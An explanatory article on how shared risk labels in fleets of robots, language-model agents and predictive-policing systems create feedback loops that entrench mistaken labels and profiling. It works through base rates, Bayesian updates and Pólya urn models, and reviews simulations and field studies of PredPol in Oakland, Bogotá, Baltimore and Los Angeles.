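# Shared risk labels in fleets of learning agents and how they reinforce profiling

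## What a shared risk label is and how fleets of agents use one

A shared risk label is a stored statement that a place, person or group is dangerous or suspect, and that many agents can read and act on. An agent here is anything that observes, decides and acts, such as a delivery robot, a warehouse vehicle, a program built on a language model, or sometimes a police officer or a company. A fleet is a group of agents that act separately but read from and write to the same memory. The map, database or model that holds this memory is their shared store. A label affects where the fleet goes and how it behaves there, which determines what evidence about the label it collects next. Because of this feedback loop, the fleet can collect evidence that seems to confirm a mistaken label.

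Suppose 100 delivery robots share one map of a city, and one comes back from Mill Street with a broken sensor. The fleet's software marks Mill Street "unsafe", and from then on the other 99 robots treat the street as dangerous, although none of them has had trouble there. The mark would be the same whether someone kicked the robot or the sensor was about to fail anyway.

Mill Street is invented, but some real fleets do share hazard maps. Coco Robotics runs roughly 1,000 delivery robots in the United States and Europe, and Gioino (2026), in *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*, described how they log obstacles on a common sidewalk map. The system sorts each obstacle into a category and gives it a lifetime, perhaps six hours for a toppled scooter and a week for construction work, and the next robot to pass checks whether it is still there. This works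 well for scooters, because one look shows whether the scooter is gone. But a robot that crosses Mill Street unharmed provides only weak evidence that the street is safe, since most trips down a dangerous street also end well.

Few field studies have tested whether risk labels reinforce themselves in deployed robot fleets. Most of the evidence comes from predictive policing, blacklists of people, and laboratory experiments with software. For example, *MemEvoBench* (2026) stores a language-model agent's answers in the agent's own memory and tests whether early mistakes distort later answers. How far this evidence applies to robots on a pavement is partly a matter of judgement.

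### What a label holds, and what a bare verdict loses

A careful entry for Mill Street would have six fields.

| Field | Example entry | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Mill Street, between two named junctions | Whether the warning covers the side streets |
| Verdict | Unsafe | What conclusion the fleet drew |
| Severity | One broken sensor | Whether the danger is a scratch or a total loss |
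| Source | Robot 17, no human check | Whether anyone confirmed the cause |
| Date | 3 March, 23:40 | Whether the danger has passed, or exists only at night |
| Number of visits | 150, one with damage | How often nothing happened |

Most of these fields record observations of what happened on a visit, whereas "unsafe" is a verdict that someone or something reached from those observations. If the store keeps only the verdict, the most serious loss is probably the number of visits, because one accident in three visits is alarming, while one in 150 may be ordinary bad luck. A list of unsafe streets also doesn't distinguish streets that robots have crossed safely from streets that no robot has entered. *SAFARI* (2026), a system that sends a robot to scout hazardous sites before people go in, avoids this by marking each area as dangerous, observed to be safe, or unobserved.

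Experiments with language models suggest what can go wrong when agents keep conclusions and discard the observations behind them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that rewrite past attempts at a task into short written lessons. They took 19 puzzles that the model GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory, supplied the correct solutions, and had the model revise its lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, its score stayed at 100%, so the damage came from the repeated rewriting and not from bad material. Zhang and colleagues trace part of the failure to lessons that lose the conditions under which they held. The study tested lessons about puzzles, not warnings about streets, but a one-word label such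 as "unsafe" also leaves out conditions, including the hour, the weather and the robot's state of repair.

### Base rates and false positives

The base rate is how often harm occurs in general, before anyone looks at a particular street. A false positive is a warning about something that is safe. Fleets that ignore the base rate produce many false positives.

Suppose the city has 200 equally safe streets, and one trip in 500 ends in a damaging accident. The fleet makes 1,000 trips a day, five on each street. After 30 days each street has had 150 visits, and the chance of at least one accident there is 1 − (499/500)^150, or about 26%. If the software labels a street as risky after its first accident, and the robots keep using labelled streets, about 52 streets will be labelled by the end of the month, all of them wrongly. A single robot with a private memory would have made 300 trips and had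 0.6 accidents on average, so it would usually label at most one street. As a member of the fleet it receives all 52 wrong labels, because the same faulty rule is applied to every robot's accidents and the results are shared.

A better rule weighs each accident against the base rate. Srivastava, Suresh and Nieto-Granda (2025), in *Behaviorally Adaptive Multi-Robot Hazard Localization in Failure-Prone, Communication-Denied Environments*, built a hazard map that has room for this. Their simulated robots explore without radio contact, so the base learns only whether each one returned. For every square of a grid the base holds a probability p that the square is hazardous. A hazardous square destroys a robot with probability λ, its lethality, and a robot may also break down in a safe square with probability γ. For a single square, Bayes' rule turns one loss into a new probability:

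p′ = λp / (λp + γ(1 − p))

Suppose λ is 0.7 and γ is 0.1. If p starts at 0.5, which the map uses to mean "no knowledge", losing one robot raises the probability of a hazard to 87.5%. If p starts at a base rate of 2%, the same loss raises it to only 12.5%. Much of the 87.5% therefore comes from the starting value of 0.5.

Safe returns matter as much as losses. Wolek, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Path Planning with a Multi-Vehicle Team Through Uncertain Risk Regions*, send simulated vehicles one at a time across terrain with hidden danger zones and use each vehicle's path to plan the next one's. If g is the probability that a zone is centred on a given spot, and f is the chance that such a zone disables a vehicle on one visit within its range, then an uneventful visit changes g to

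g′ = (1 − f)g / (1 − fg)

This update multiplies the odds of a danger zone by (1 − f) after each uneventful visit. With f at 0.3, ten such visits reduce a 50% probability to under 3%. The update is impossible with a store that holds only accidents, so warnings there can only accumulate. However, the model has no counterpart to γ, because its vehicles fail only inside danger zones. A flat battery would therefore count as proof that a zone lay within range.

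### A biased estimate is not the same as unfair treatment

An estimate is biased if it is consistently too high or consistently too low. If the robots log every accident but the software drops half of the uneventful visits, the estimated accident rate for Mill Street will be about double the true rate, and more data collected the same way will not correct it.

Unfair treatment is a separate complaint about whom a decision harms, and it can follow from an accurate figure. Suppose Mill Street really is twice as risky as the average street and the company stops delivering there. Residents who have never touched a robot lose the service because of where they live. *Fair navigation planning* (2020) describes a case that involves no false belief, in which a rescue robot finds many people, mainly those at highest risk, but favours a city's white population because that population lives slightly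 closer to the base station. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) cites similar work on delivery robots, whose planned routes can reproduce a city's segregation by age and race, and better estimates of danger would not fix that problem or the rescue robot's.

Profiling means treating an individual or a place according to statistics about the category it belongs to. It doesn't always wrong anyone. In March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot crashed through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter after three of its sensors failed at once. According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), the company then changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. The new rule treats all bus shelters as a risk because of one accident, but it adds only a few seconds per delivery. Generalizing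 from one case in this way can wrong people when the category is a neighbourhood or a group of people.

### How fleets pool experience, and why they should

The case for pooling is strong, partly because a fleet can detect a dangerous street much sooner than one robot could. A single robot passes down Mill Street about 1.5 times a month. If the street were ten times as dangerous as the others, damaging a robot on one visit in 50, that robot would take almost three years on average to have its first accident there. The fleet, with 150 visits a month, would expect three accidents in the first month. Sharing therefore spreads false positives but also supplies the visit counts that could expose them. It also reduces damage, because all 100 robots can learn from one accident, while robots with private memories would each have to be damaged to learn the same thing.

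*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) measured the benefit of pooling experience on real robots. Up to 96 two-armed robots practised tabletop tasks and sent recordings of their attempts to a common training system, with each attempt labelled by a person as a success or failure. The system used successful attempts as examples to imitate and failed ones to decide which examples to practise most, then sent an updated control policy to the whole fleet. On packing a phone into its box, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% in tests on two robots that had contributed no data. With 16 robots it reached 86.7%, and with eight it fell below the starting rate, possibly because eight robots did not collect enough varied successes. Each robot practised for the same time whatever the size of the fleet, so the gain reflects more experience as well as more robots. These robots shared skills rather than warnings,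 but a policy trained this way is also a shared store, and nobody can find and delete a particular entry in it, such as the one for Mill Street.

Warehouse robots offer a closer parallel to the shared map. *Industrial ReMEmbR* (Yammine, Wahidi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a common problem in which clutter half-blocks an aisle, the fleet's central software keeps sending robots through it, and each robot loses time getting around the clutter. In the paper's system, a computer on each robot converts three-second video clips into lists of 768 numbers, with similar scenes getting similar lists. The robot uploads each list with its position and the time. A server compares the list with two reference lists, one built from phrases such as "a warehouse aisle blocked by a pallet" and the other from descriptions of an empty aisle. It then labels the record "traffic" or "clear", depending on which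 reference list is closer. Every ten seconds, a map service queries a language-model agent about whether there is traffic ahead of each robot and colours that robot's zone to match the answer. The fleet's software can then take the zone into account when it plans routes.

Along with the verdict, each record points to compressed image data, from which an operator can later obtain a description of what the robot's camera recorded. This matters because the verdicts are often wrong. On 914 simulated frames, the system recognised 73.8% of those with traffic and 68.7% of those without, so it raised a false alarm on nearly a third of the clear ones. Because two thirds of the test frames contained traffic, about 82% of its "traffic" verdicts were right. With the same error rates, only about 11% would be right in a warehouse where one aisle view in 20 had traffic. A wrong colour does little harm as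 long as robots keep passing through and the map refreshes every ten seconds, but it would do more if each verdict stood for a month.

Language-model agents share text instead of video. One agent in a company may update a customer's billing record, and others that handle scheduling or compliance then act on the change. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) defines an entry in shared memory by its writer, content, permitted readers, time and provenance (the record of where it came from). None of the five counts the times nothing happened. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that stored entries save agents from repeating work and let them adapt without retraining. It also warns that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher.

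### Three uses of the same label

The word "unsafe" does not specify what a reader of the map should do. Ding and colleagues recommend asking whether each stored item serves as evidence, a preference, a policy or a command ready to execute, but many stores do not record this. Three uses matter most because each affects later evidence differently.

A delivery company will usually want its robots to stay out of areas labeled risky. In *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (2025), robots share the danger zones they discover with every teammate in radio contact, and each robot plans its movements around a zone under a probabilistic constraint. The decision to stay away can also come from people rather than a learned map. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo withdrew its driverless vehicles from downtown Los Angeles after protesters burned several of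 its cars in the city in June 2025. The effect on the record is the same, because a fleet that stays out of an area makes no new observations there.

The fleet might instead keep serving Mill Street but treat the people there warily. A robot could keep its lid locked for longer or film everyone who comes near, and a guard who has read the label might question passers-by he would ignore elsewhere. People notice such treatment and may respond with irritation or worse, so part of what the agent then records is a reaction to its own behaviour.

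Unlike the delivery company, police forces and inspectors often search more where the label indicates higher risk. The extra visits add observations to a thin record, but they can also skew it, because some incidents are recorded only when an agent goes to look. These discovered incidents differ from reported ones, which enter the record because someone else, such as a victim, came forward, regardless of where the patrols were.

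## Why searching where a label points makes the label look right

When patrols go where past records mark a high risk, they add new records mainly in those places, even if those places are no worse than others. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) explains the problem through PredPol, a company whose software forecasts crime for police departments with a model that also works for earthquakes. Seismographs are everywhere, so they register a tremor whether or not anyone expected it, but there are too few police officers to cover a city in the same way.

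*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) turns this worry into a small mathematical model. The model describes police patrols, but the same arithmetic would apply to a fleet of security robots that search for break-ins and log what they find in a shared store.

### Two districts and an urn

In probability theory, an urn is a container of coloured balls that are drawn at random. Here it stands for the shared record of a city with two districts, North and South. Each red ball is a recorded incident in North, and each black ball is one in South.

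1. Draw a ball at random and note its colour.
2. Send the patrol to the district of that colour.
3. The patrol discovers an incident there with a probability equal to the district's true incident rate.
4. Put the ball back. After a discovery, add one more ball of the same colour. After an uneventful visit, add nothing.

A district with 60% of the balls therefore gets 60% of the patrols on average. Uneventful visits don't change the ball counts, and a district can gain a ball only while the patrol is there.

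Suppose both districts have a rate of 10% and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. Whichever district happens to have the first discovery then holds two balls out of three, and gets two thirds of the patrols until the next discovery. After two discoveries the urn holds three red balls and one black, two of each, or one red and three black, and each of these outcomes has a probability of one third. The pattern continues. Any particular sequence of n discoveries, k of them in North, has probability

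k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1) whatever k is, so every split is equally likely. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the long-run version: North's share settles down to a fixed value, and that value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. In half of all such cities, one of two identical districts would end up with more than three quarters of the patrols.

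A longer starting record reduces the effect of luck but preserves any error already in it. If the urn starts with 12 red balls and 10 black, North's final share will average 55%, and about two times in three it will fall between 44% and 65%.

Sharing an urn makes a lopsided split of the fleet's patrols much more likely. Suppose 100 robots each kept a private urn that started with one ball of each colour. Some would drift towards North and others towards South, and in 95% of cases between 44% and 56% of the fleet's patrols would go to North. If all 100 robots draw from one urn, the same early draws influence them all, and any split is as likely as any other.

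### A small difference in rates

Now let North's rate be a and South's rate b, and let z be the share of red balls. A round adds az red balls on average and b(1 − z) black ones. Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, analyses such urns through their drift, the average push on z in each round. Apart from a factor that shrinks as the urn fills, the drift here is

f(z) = (a − b)z(1 − z)

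If the rates are equal, the drift is zero at every value of z, so nothing corrects the early luck. If a is larger than b, the drift is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and z climbs towards 100%. The gap between the rates affects only how fast it climbs. With rates of 11% and 10%, an allocation in proportion to the true rates would send about 52% of patrols to North, but in the urn model nearly all of them eventually go there. Aletti, May and Secchi (2008), in *A Central Limit Theorem, and related results*, proved that z approaches 100% with probability one even if some draws add no balls, as happens here when a patrol finds nothing (about nine times in ten).

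But "eventually" can be a very long time. May and Flournoy (2009), in *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn*, showed that after n patrols the lower-rate district's share shrinks in proportion to n^(b/a − 1), where a is the higher rate and b the lower. For rates of 20% and 10%, the exponent is −1/2, so once the share is small, halving it takes four times as many patrols. For 11% and 10%, the exponent is −1/11, and halving the share takes about 2,000 times as many. Over any period a city would use such a system, early luck would probably matter more than a one-point difference in rates.

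May and Flournoy were interested in this urn because doctors can use it in clinical trials. The colours stand for two treatments, good results add balls, and more and more patients get the treatment that works better. In a trial, one colour is meant to take over. In policing, the trouble comes when people read the contents of the urn as a measurement of crime, because a difference of 11 to 10 can then look like many to almost none.

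### What reported incidents change

To include reported incidents, such as burglaries that victims call in, let each round also add r red balls and s black ones on average, regardless of the draw. The drift becomes

f(z) = (a − b)z(1 − z) + r(1 − z) − sz

With equal discovery rates, the part containing a − b vanishes, and the record settles at r/(r + s), North's share of the reports. If both districts produce equally many reports, this share is 50%, and early luck no longer decides the outcome. Pemantle notes that the urn still ends up evenly split, although slowly, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other.

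Reports are less effective when the rates differ. The table gives North's long-run share of patrols, calculated by setting the drift to zero and assuming that residents of both districts report incidents in proportion to how often they occur.

| Average reports from a district per round, relative to its discovery rate per visit | Rates 11% and 10% (true share 52%) | Rates 20% and 10% (true share 67%) |
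|---|---|---|
| Equal | 54% | 73% |
| One tenth | 63% | 92% |
| One hundredth | 91% | 99% |
| No reports | 100% | 100% |

Plentiful reports bring the record close to the truth, but North's share stays too high in every row. This illustrates Ensign and colleagues' conclusion that reports weaken the loop but don't remove it unless the system also adjusts the discovered incidents before they enter the record.

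The table also makes the reports look more reliable than they are. If North's residents call twice as readily as South's, two equally safe districts will settle at 67% and 33%. Patrols may also affect the number of reports. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol and found that calls about gunshots became more frequent in the places where the software sent officers. The increase was between 0.51 and 0.58 calls per 1,000 observations of a place during a shift, against an average of 0.49. Jabri suggests that residents may be more likely to call when officers are nearby, or that the officers may have heard the shots and called them in themselves. In the second case, incidents that officers discovered would be recorded as calls from the public.

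### When every patrol goes to the top of the list

The urn model allocates patrols in proportion to the record, but many systems use a ranking instead. In the jurisdiction that Jabri studied, PredPol divided the map into 500-foot squares and flagged the 24 with the highest predicted risk in each police district on every shift. Officers were to patrol these squares between calls.

Ranking districts by recorded incidents can turn a trivial lead into a large one. Suppose a fleet makes 100 patrols a day, and the record lists 12 incidents in North and 10 in South. Each patrol has a 10% chance of discovering an incident in either district. The table compares sending every patrol to the top district with dividing patrols in proportion to the record, using average numbers of discoveries.

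| | All patrols to the top district | Patrols in proportion to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 to 10 (North has 55%) | 12 to 10 (55%) |
| After one day | 22 to 10 (69%) | 17.5 to 14.5 (55%) |
| After two days | 32 to 10 (76%) | 22.9 to 19.1 (55%) |

Dividing the patrols keeps the original error the same size on average. Sending them all to North makes the error grow every day, and someone who checked the label against the new data would find 20 new incidents in North and none in South. If the label were much further off and South's true rate were 30%, proportional patrols would gradually shift there, but a fleet that always went to the top-ranked district would never visit South and so would not discover the error.

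Other rules fall between these two or are gentler than both. In *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, Oliveira studies processes in which the chance that the next ball goes into a bin is proportional to x^p, where x is the number of balls already there. With p = 1, this is the urn with equal rates. For any p above 1, one bin eventually gets every new ball, and for any p below 1, the bins end up with equal shares. With p = 2, a record of 12 to 10 would give North 59% of the next day's patrols, and with p = ½ it would give 52%. When p is above 1, a clear leader can take a long time to emerge, but its lead then tends to last. For example, a bin with 52% of an already large total will almost certainly never fall back to 51%. The strength of the loop therefore depends on both what the record contains and how the designers turn it into patrols.

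PredPol's flags in Jabri's data moved around far more than the two-district example would suggest. Of the 1,924 squares flagged at least once in about nine months, 48% were flagged for fewer than six day shifts, and only about 6% for more than 100. Two likely reasons are that the formula gives less weight to older incidents and that it used offences such as car theft and robbery, which victims often report. The turnover suggests that such a system need not keep officers in the same few blocks indefinitely, although flags could still move around within one neighbourhood.

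### Relaxing the assumptions

The runaway result needs three assumptions: that discoveries depend on presence, that the record leaves out uneventful visits, and that patrols don't deter anyone.

If fixed sensors in both districts recorded every incident, the location of the patrols would not affect the record. With ten new incidents a day in each district, the count would go from 12-10 to 22-20 and then 32-30, and North's share would fall from 55% to 52%. Real systems lie between this and the urn. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) points out that arrests are only one of several sources that current patrol software uses. The loop should be strongest for drug offences, which rarely have a victim who calls the police, and weaker for stolen cars.

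Counting uneventful visits also reduces the error. Suppose the 12 and 10 incidents each came from 100 visits, giving estimated rates of 12% and 10%. After a day with every patrol in North, its estimate is 22 out of 200, or 11%, and after another day it is 32 out of 300, or 10.7%. The count of incidents keeps rising, but the estimated rate falls towards the true 10%. May and Flournoy proved that even the less favoured option keeps getting visits without limit under proportional patrols, so the estimates for both districts approach the true rates.

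An estimate that accounts for visit counts can still stay wrong if patrols always go where they seem most useful at the moment. *Predictive Enforcement* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2024) models a policymaker who learns correctly from visits with and without detections. A neighbourhood switches at random between a safe state and a high-crime state, and a patrol sent there cannot go to another neighbourhood with a known crime rate. Suppose a visit is worthwhile only if the probability of the high-crime state is above 40%, while the neighbourhood is in that state 30% of the time. After a quiet spell, the policymaker's estimate falls below 40% and the patrols stop. Without visits, the estimate drifts towards the long-run average of 30%, so it never again reaches the level that would justify a patrol, even during a crime wave.

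In the long run, this "greedy" policy does no better than one that ignores crime data, and it can send too many patrols to neighbourhoods long known for crime. Che and colleagues find that the best policy patrols at lower probabilities of crime than the greedy one does, because a visit also provides information. Residents' reports also improve the greedy policy, but they help less as they become rarer. The policymaker in their model is unprejudiced and makes no statistical mistakes, so the greedy policy's failures come entirely from choosing each visit for its immediate benefit.

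The third assumption, that patrols don't deter crime, is the least realistic for police work. Speakers at a National Academies workshop said the hope is that sending officers to predicted locations will deter crime. Jabri found that the patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by nearly 30% in the flagged squares, with no sign that the crime moved to neighboring squares.

If the record held only discovered incidents, deterrence of that size would slow the loop but not reverse it. In the two-district example, a patrolled district's discovery rate would be 7% instead of 10%. North's count would go from 12 to 19 to 26 while South's stayed at 10, so North's share would still rise from 55% to 72%.

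When the record includes only incidents that victims report, deterrence can make the loop correct itself. Suppose victims report ten incidents a day in a district without patrols and seven in a district with them. If the record starts at 12 incidents in North and 10 in South, patrols go to North, and after a day the record is 19 in North and 20 in South. The patrols then move to South, and after another day the record is 29 in North and 27 in South. The lead keeps alternating, and the gap between the districts doesn't keep growing.

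*Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) studies a more detailed version of this behaviour, in which simulated police drift towards areas with more reported burglaries but receive the data late. With short delays, the police keep crime fairly steady. Intermediate delays cause strong swings because officers respond to a situation that has already changed. Very long delays weaken the connection between crime and patrols.

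Which pattern appears therefore depends on the kind of incident. Jabri found weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents increased in the flagged squares, as one would expect for offences that officers mostly discover themselves. Deterrence would not reduce the number of incidents recorded by a fleet of robots that looks for broken kerbs or gas leaks, since patrols do not deter these faults.

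## What studies of predictive policing found

Most of the evidence for a feedback loop in predictive policing comes from simulations. Researchers take a city's crime records, or made-up data, and calculate what would happen if officers went wherever a forecasting program sent them. They set the true number of crimes in the simulation, but they have to guess how much extra crime a patrol would discover. Field studies follow real officers, but nobody knows how many crimes those officers missed.

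### Records that are skewed from the start

The best-known simulation concerns drug crime in Oakland, California. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated drug use without relying on police data. They combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but two areas with largely non-white and low-income residents, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

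Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records and noted which map squares it would have flagged on each day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly the same rate. The forecasts only repeated a skew that the records already contained, so this result does not yet show a feedback loop.

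To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra incidents to the data for later days. The algorithm then predicted that a growing share of the city's drug crime would happen in the flagged squares. Nobody measured the 20% in Oakland, so the simulation shows only what would follow if it were true. The assumption is fairly mild, because it inflates the record of a square flagged every day by only a fifth, whereas in the urn model one district can end up with nearly all the patrols.

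Critics replied that the test was unrealistic. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, noted that the study did not involve any actual PredPol predictions, and PredPol has said that it uses neither drug offences nor arrests. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data also included drug incidents without an arrest. Lum had chosen drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check on it. Lum's stronger argument is that using crime reports would remove the problem only if police heard about crime equally well everywhere and were selective only when making arrests.

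Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested this point without arrest data. They used a survey of about 10,000 people in the 19 urban districts of Bogotá, Colombia. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of those victims had told the police.

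Differences in reporting rates can distort a crime map. In the district of Usaquén, 18% of residents were victims of crime and 13% of those victims reported it, so the police heard from about 2.3% of residents. In the district of Kennedy, 13% were victims and 28% of them reported it, so the police heard from about 3.6%. Police records would make Kennedy look more than one and a half times as dangerous as Usaquén, although its residents were less likely to be victims.

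Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of artificial crimes at the survey's rates and trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of them. Each day for 189 days, the model picked the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the highest predicted crime. When it had data on every crime, it gave each district about the right number of these hot spots. When it had data only on reported crimes, it gave Usaquén 20% of the hot spots it should have had and Kennedy 126%. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much real crime as a cell in Kennedy for the model to flag it. A much simpler model, which averages past counts with more weight on recent days, made similar errors, so the errors came mainly from the data.

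This simulation had no patrols, so wrong forecasts could not distort later data. Uneven reporting alone made the map wrong from the first day onward. Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct it by dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. Most districts then got roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong cells, because the correction raised every cell in a district by the same factor. Real forecasts might be less accurate, since the simulated crimes came from the same kind of model that was used to predict them.

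Uneven reporting also does not necessarily disadvantage minority neighbourhoods. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both victim and attacker were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings.

### Starting from crimes scattered at random

The urn model implies that a loop can start by chance, even when the early records aren't skewed. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, tested this by scattering simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares and applying a PredPol-type model. Police recorded about 30% of the crimes by default and a larger share in squares where the model predicted more crime. A loop was visible by the tenth simulated day. By day 48, the squares had split into one group with many recorded crimes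 and another with few, although crime was equally likely in all of them.

The feedback loop depended on how much patrols increased the recording of crime. When the researchers raised the default recording rate and lowered the maximum, the squares did not split. When they excluded police-generated reports from the data, the model correctly treated the crimes as random background.

The study's result for Kent, the English county whose police adopted PredPol in 2013, is weak, although people sometimes describe the paper as a study of that county. The "Kent-like" data came from Hackney, a London borough that the paper mistakenly places in Kent. With so few crimes per square, the feedback loop was weaker and recorded crime bore little relation to true crime. Chapman and colleagues call this part of the study inconclusive.

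Chapman and colleagues attribute the feedback loop to PredPol's model, which assumes that each crime makes others nearby more likely and so tends to treat chance clusters as the start of a series. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) object that only the ten top-ranked regions received police, so limited patrols could have created the hotspots under any model. The ten-region limit does not match Chapman and colleagues' description of their method, in which crime recording rises gradually with predicted risk across the whole grid.

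But a version of the objection still holds. The recording rate depended on how many standard deviations a square's forecast was from the average, and standard deviations shrink when the forecasts are close together. So in a city without real hotspots, a square with a forecast only slightly above the rest could attract as much extra attention as the worst street in a city that has them. This rule is about patrols, and it could probably start a loop with any model that carries past records forward. The run without police reports supports this interpretation, because it used the same model and produced no loop.

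### Prediction compared with ordinary hot spots policing

Police sent officers to high-crime areas long before they had forecasting software, so a city deciding whether to buy it needs to know if it would do worse than the current method. In a simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's forecasts with ordinary hot spots policing, which uses a density map of past crimes. They tested one map with a month of data, which is closer to usual practice, and another with at least a year of data, the same as PredPol received. Unlike the maps, PredPol gives more weight to recent crimes.

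The simulation began on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days. Each method distributed 40 or 400 officers every day, and each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers would detect 75% of the crimes there. Detected crimes went into the record that guided the next day's patrols. In half of the settings, the record also included a random 40% of all crimes, as reports from the public. The researchers used either all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and ran each of the eight settings 20 times.

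Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings and divided officers most evenly among neighbourhoods in six. In five settings, the gap between the average shares of officers in Black and White neighbourhoods was smallest under PredPol. A neighbourhood counts as Black here if Black residents outnumber every other racial group. PredPol's advantage shrank over time. It was the most accurate method in four settings on the first day, but by the last day the long-history map was the most accurate in six.

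The next table counts the settings, out of eight, in which each kind of inequality grew during the simulation.

| Inequality that grew | PredPol | Map with one month of data | Map with a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers across individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Average share of officers, Black compared with White neighbourhoods | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Officers relative to crime, Black compared with White neighbourhoods | 6 | 4 | 6 |

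PredPol's inequalities also grew faster on most measures, although the racial gap in the average share of officers usually changed fastest under the one-month map. A trial of less than a year would therefore favour the software, but a longer one might not. Semsar and colleagues stopped at 300 days because real crime patterns shift over longer periods, making the effect of the feedback loop hard to isolate.

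The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. PredPol moved officers towards Black neighbourhoods over time when the data covered only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it covered all crimes. With all crimes, it also sent more officers to places such as Mount Vernon and Canton than their crime levels justified. Black neighbourhoods still had more officers on average in most of the simulations, so a drift towards White ones could at first narrow the racial gap. Semsar and colleagues warn that such a gap may close and then reopen with more officers in White neighbourhoods.

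These results assume that Baltimore's police records list every crime. If officers had for years recorded a larger share of offences in some neighbourhoods than in others, the simulation would treat the difference as real crime, and extra patrols there would look proportionate. The simulation also assumes that every neighbourhood reports crime at the same rate, which rules out the problem found in Bogotá, and that patrols deter nobody. The Baltimore study therefore provides better evidence that the choice of crime data can reverse a bias than it does about which residents would be over-policed.

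### What happened when real officers followed the forecasts

The closest thing to a direct field test of racial bias took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether an algorithm or a human crime analyst chose the boxes, and the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed the arrests made during the test.

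The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, and total arrests in each division were nearly the same. Inside the boxes, however, arrests were much more frequent on algorithm days. There were 61 on algorithm days and 33 on analyst days in the Foothill division, 57 and 34 in North Hollywood (adjusted for its smaller number of algorithm days), and 208 and 102 in Southwest. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the higher level of crime in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per reported crime were about the same on both kinds of days in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in Foothill.

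That adjustment assumes that patrols do not affect the number of reported crimes. The count included all types of offence, some of which officers discover themselves. If officers in a box discovered more offences and made more arrests, the ratio of arrests to reported crimes could stay level while recorded crime rose.

Comparing only the racial mix of arrests can also miss a large change in how many people police arrest in particular places. In the Southwest boxes, arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158 and arrests of Latinos from 25 to 44, while arrests of white people stayed at six. The Black share of arrests rose from 70% to 76%, but with so few arrests, that difference could easily be due to chance.

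The trial could not have detected a long-run loop, mainly because of its design. It compared the algorithm with human analysts, who had access to the same crime history and may have passed on the same skew. According to The Markup, the founders' point was that their software was no worse than people. The two methods also took turns in the same divisions, so anything officers recorded on an algorithm day could influence both the algorithm's and the analyst's map the next day, and a loop would have raised both sides of the comparison. The racial mix of arrests is also the wrong measure, as Semsar and colleagues argue, because a loop would appear as a growing concentration of patrols.

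The forecasts also targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be justified for systems that use arrests or offences where officers have more discretion. Two of the three authors, Brantingham and Mohler, had an interest in the result because they were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

Jabri's study of another large American jurisdiction compared patrolled squares with unpatrolled ones, which is a better way to measure the effect of patrols. In November 2019 the police there added burglaries to the crimes that determined the daily list of squares, but the software kept calculating the old list in the background. Jabri could therefore compare squares that officers had been told to patrol with similar squares that the old formula still picked but officers were no longer shown.

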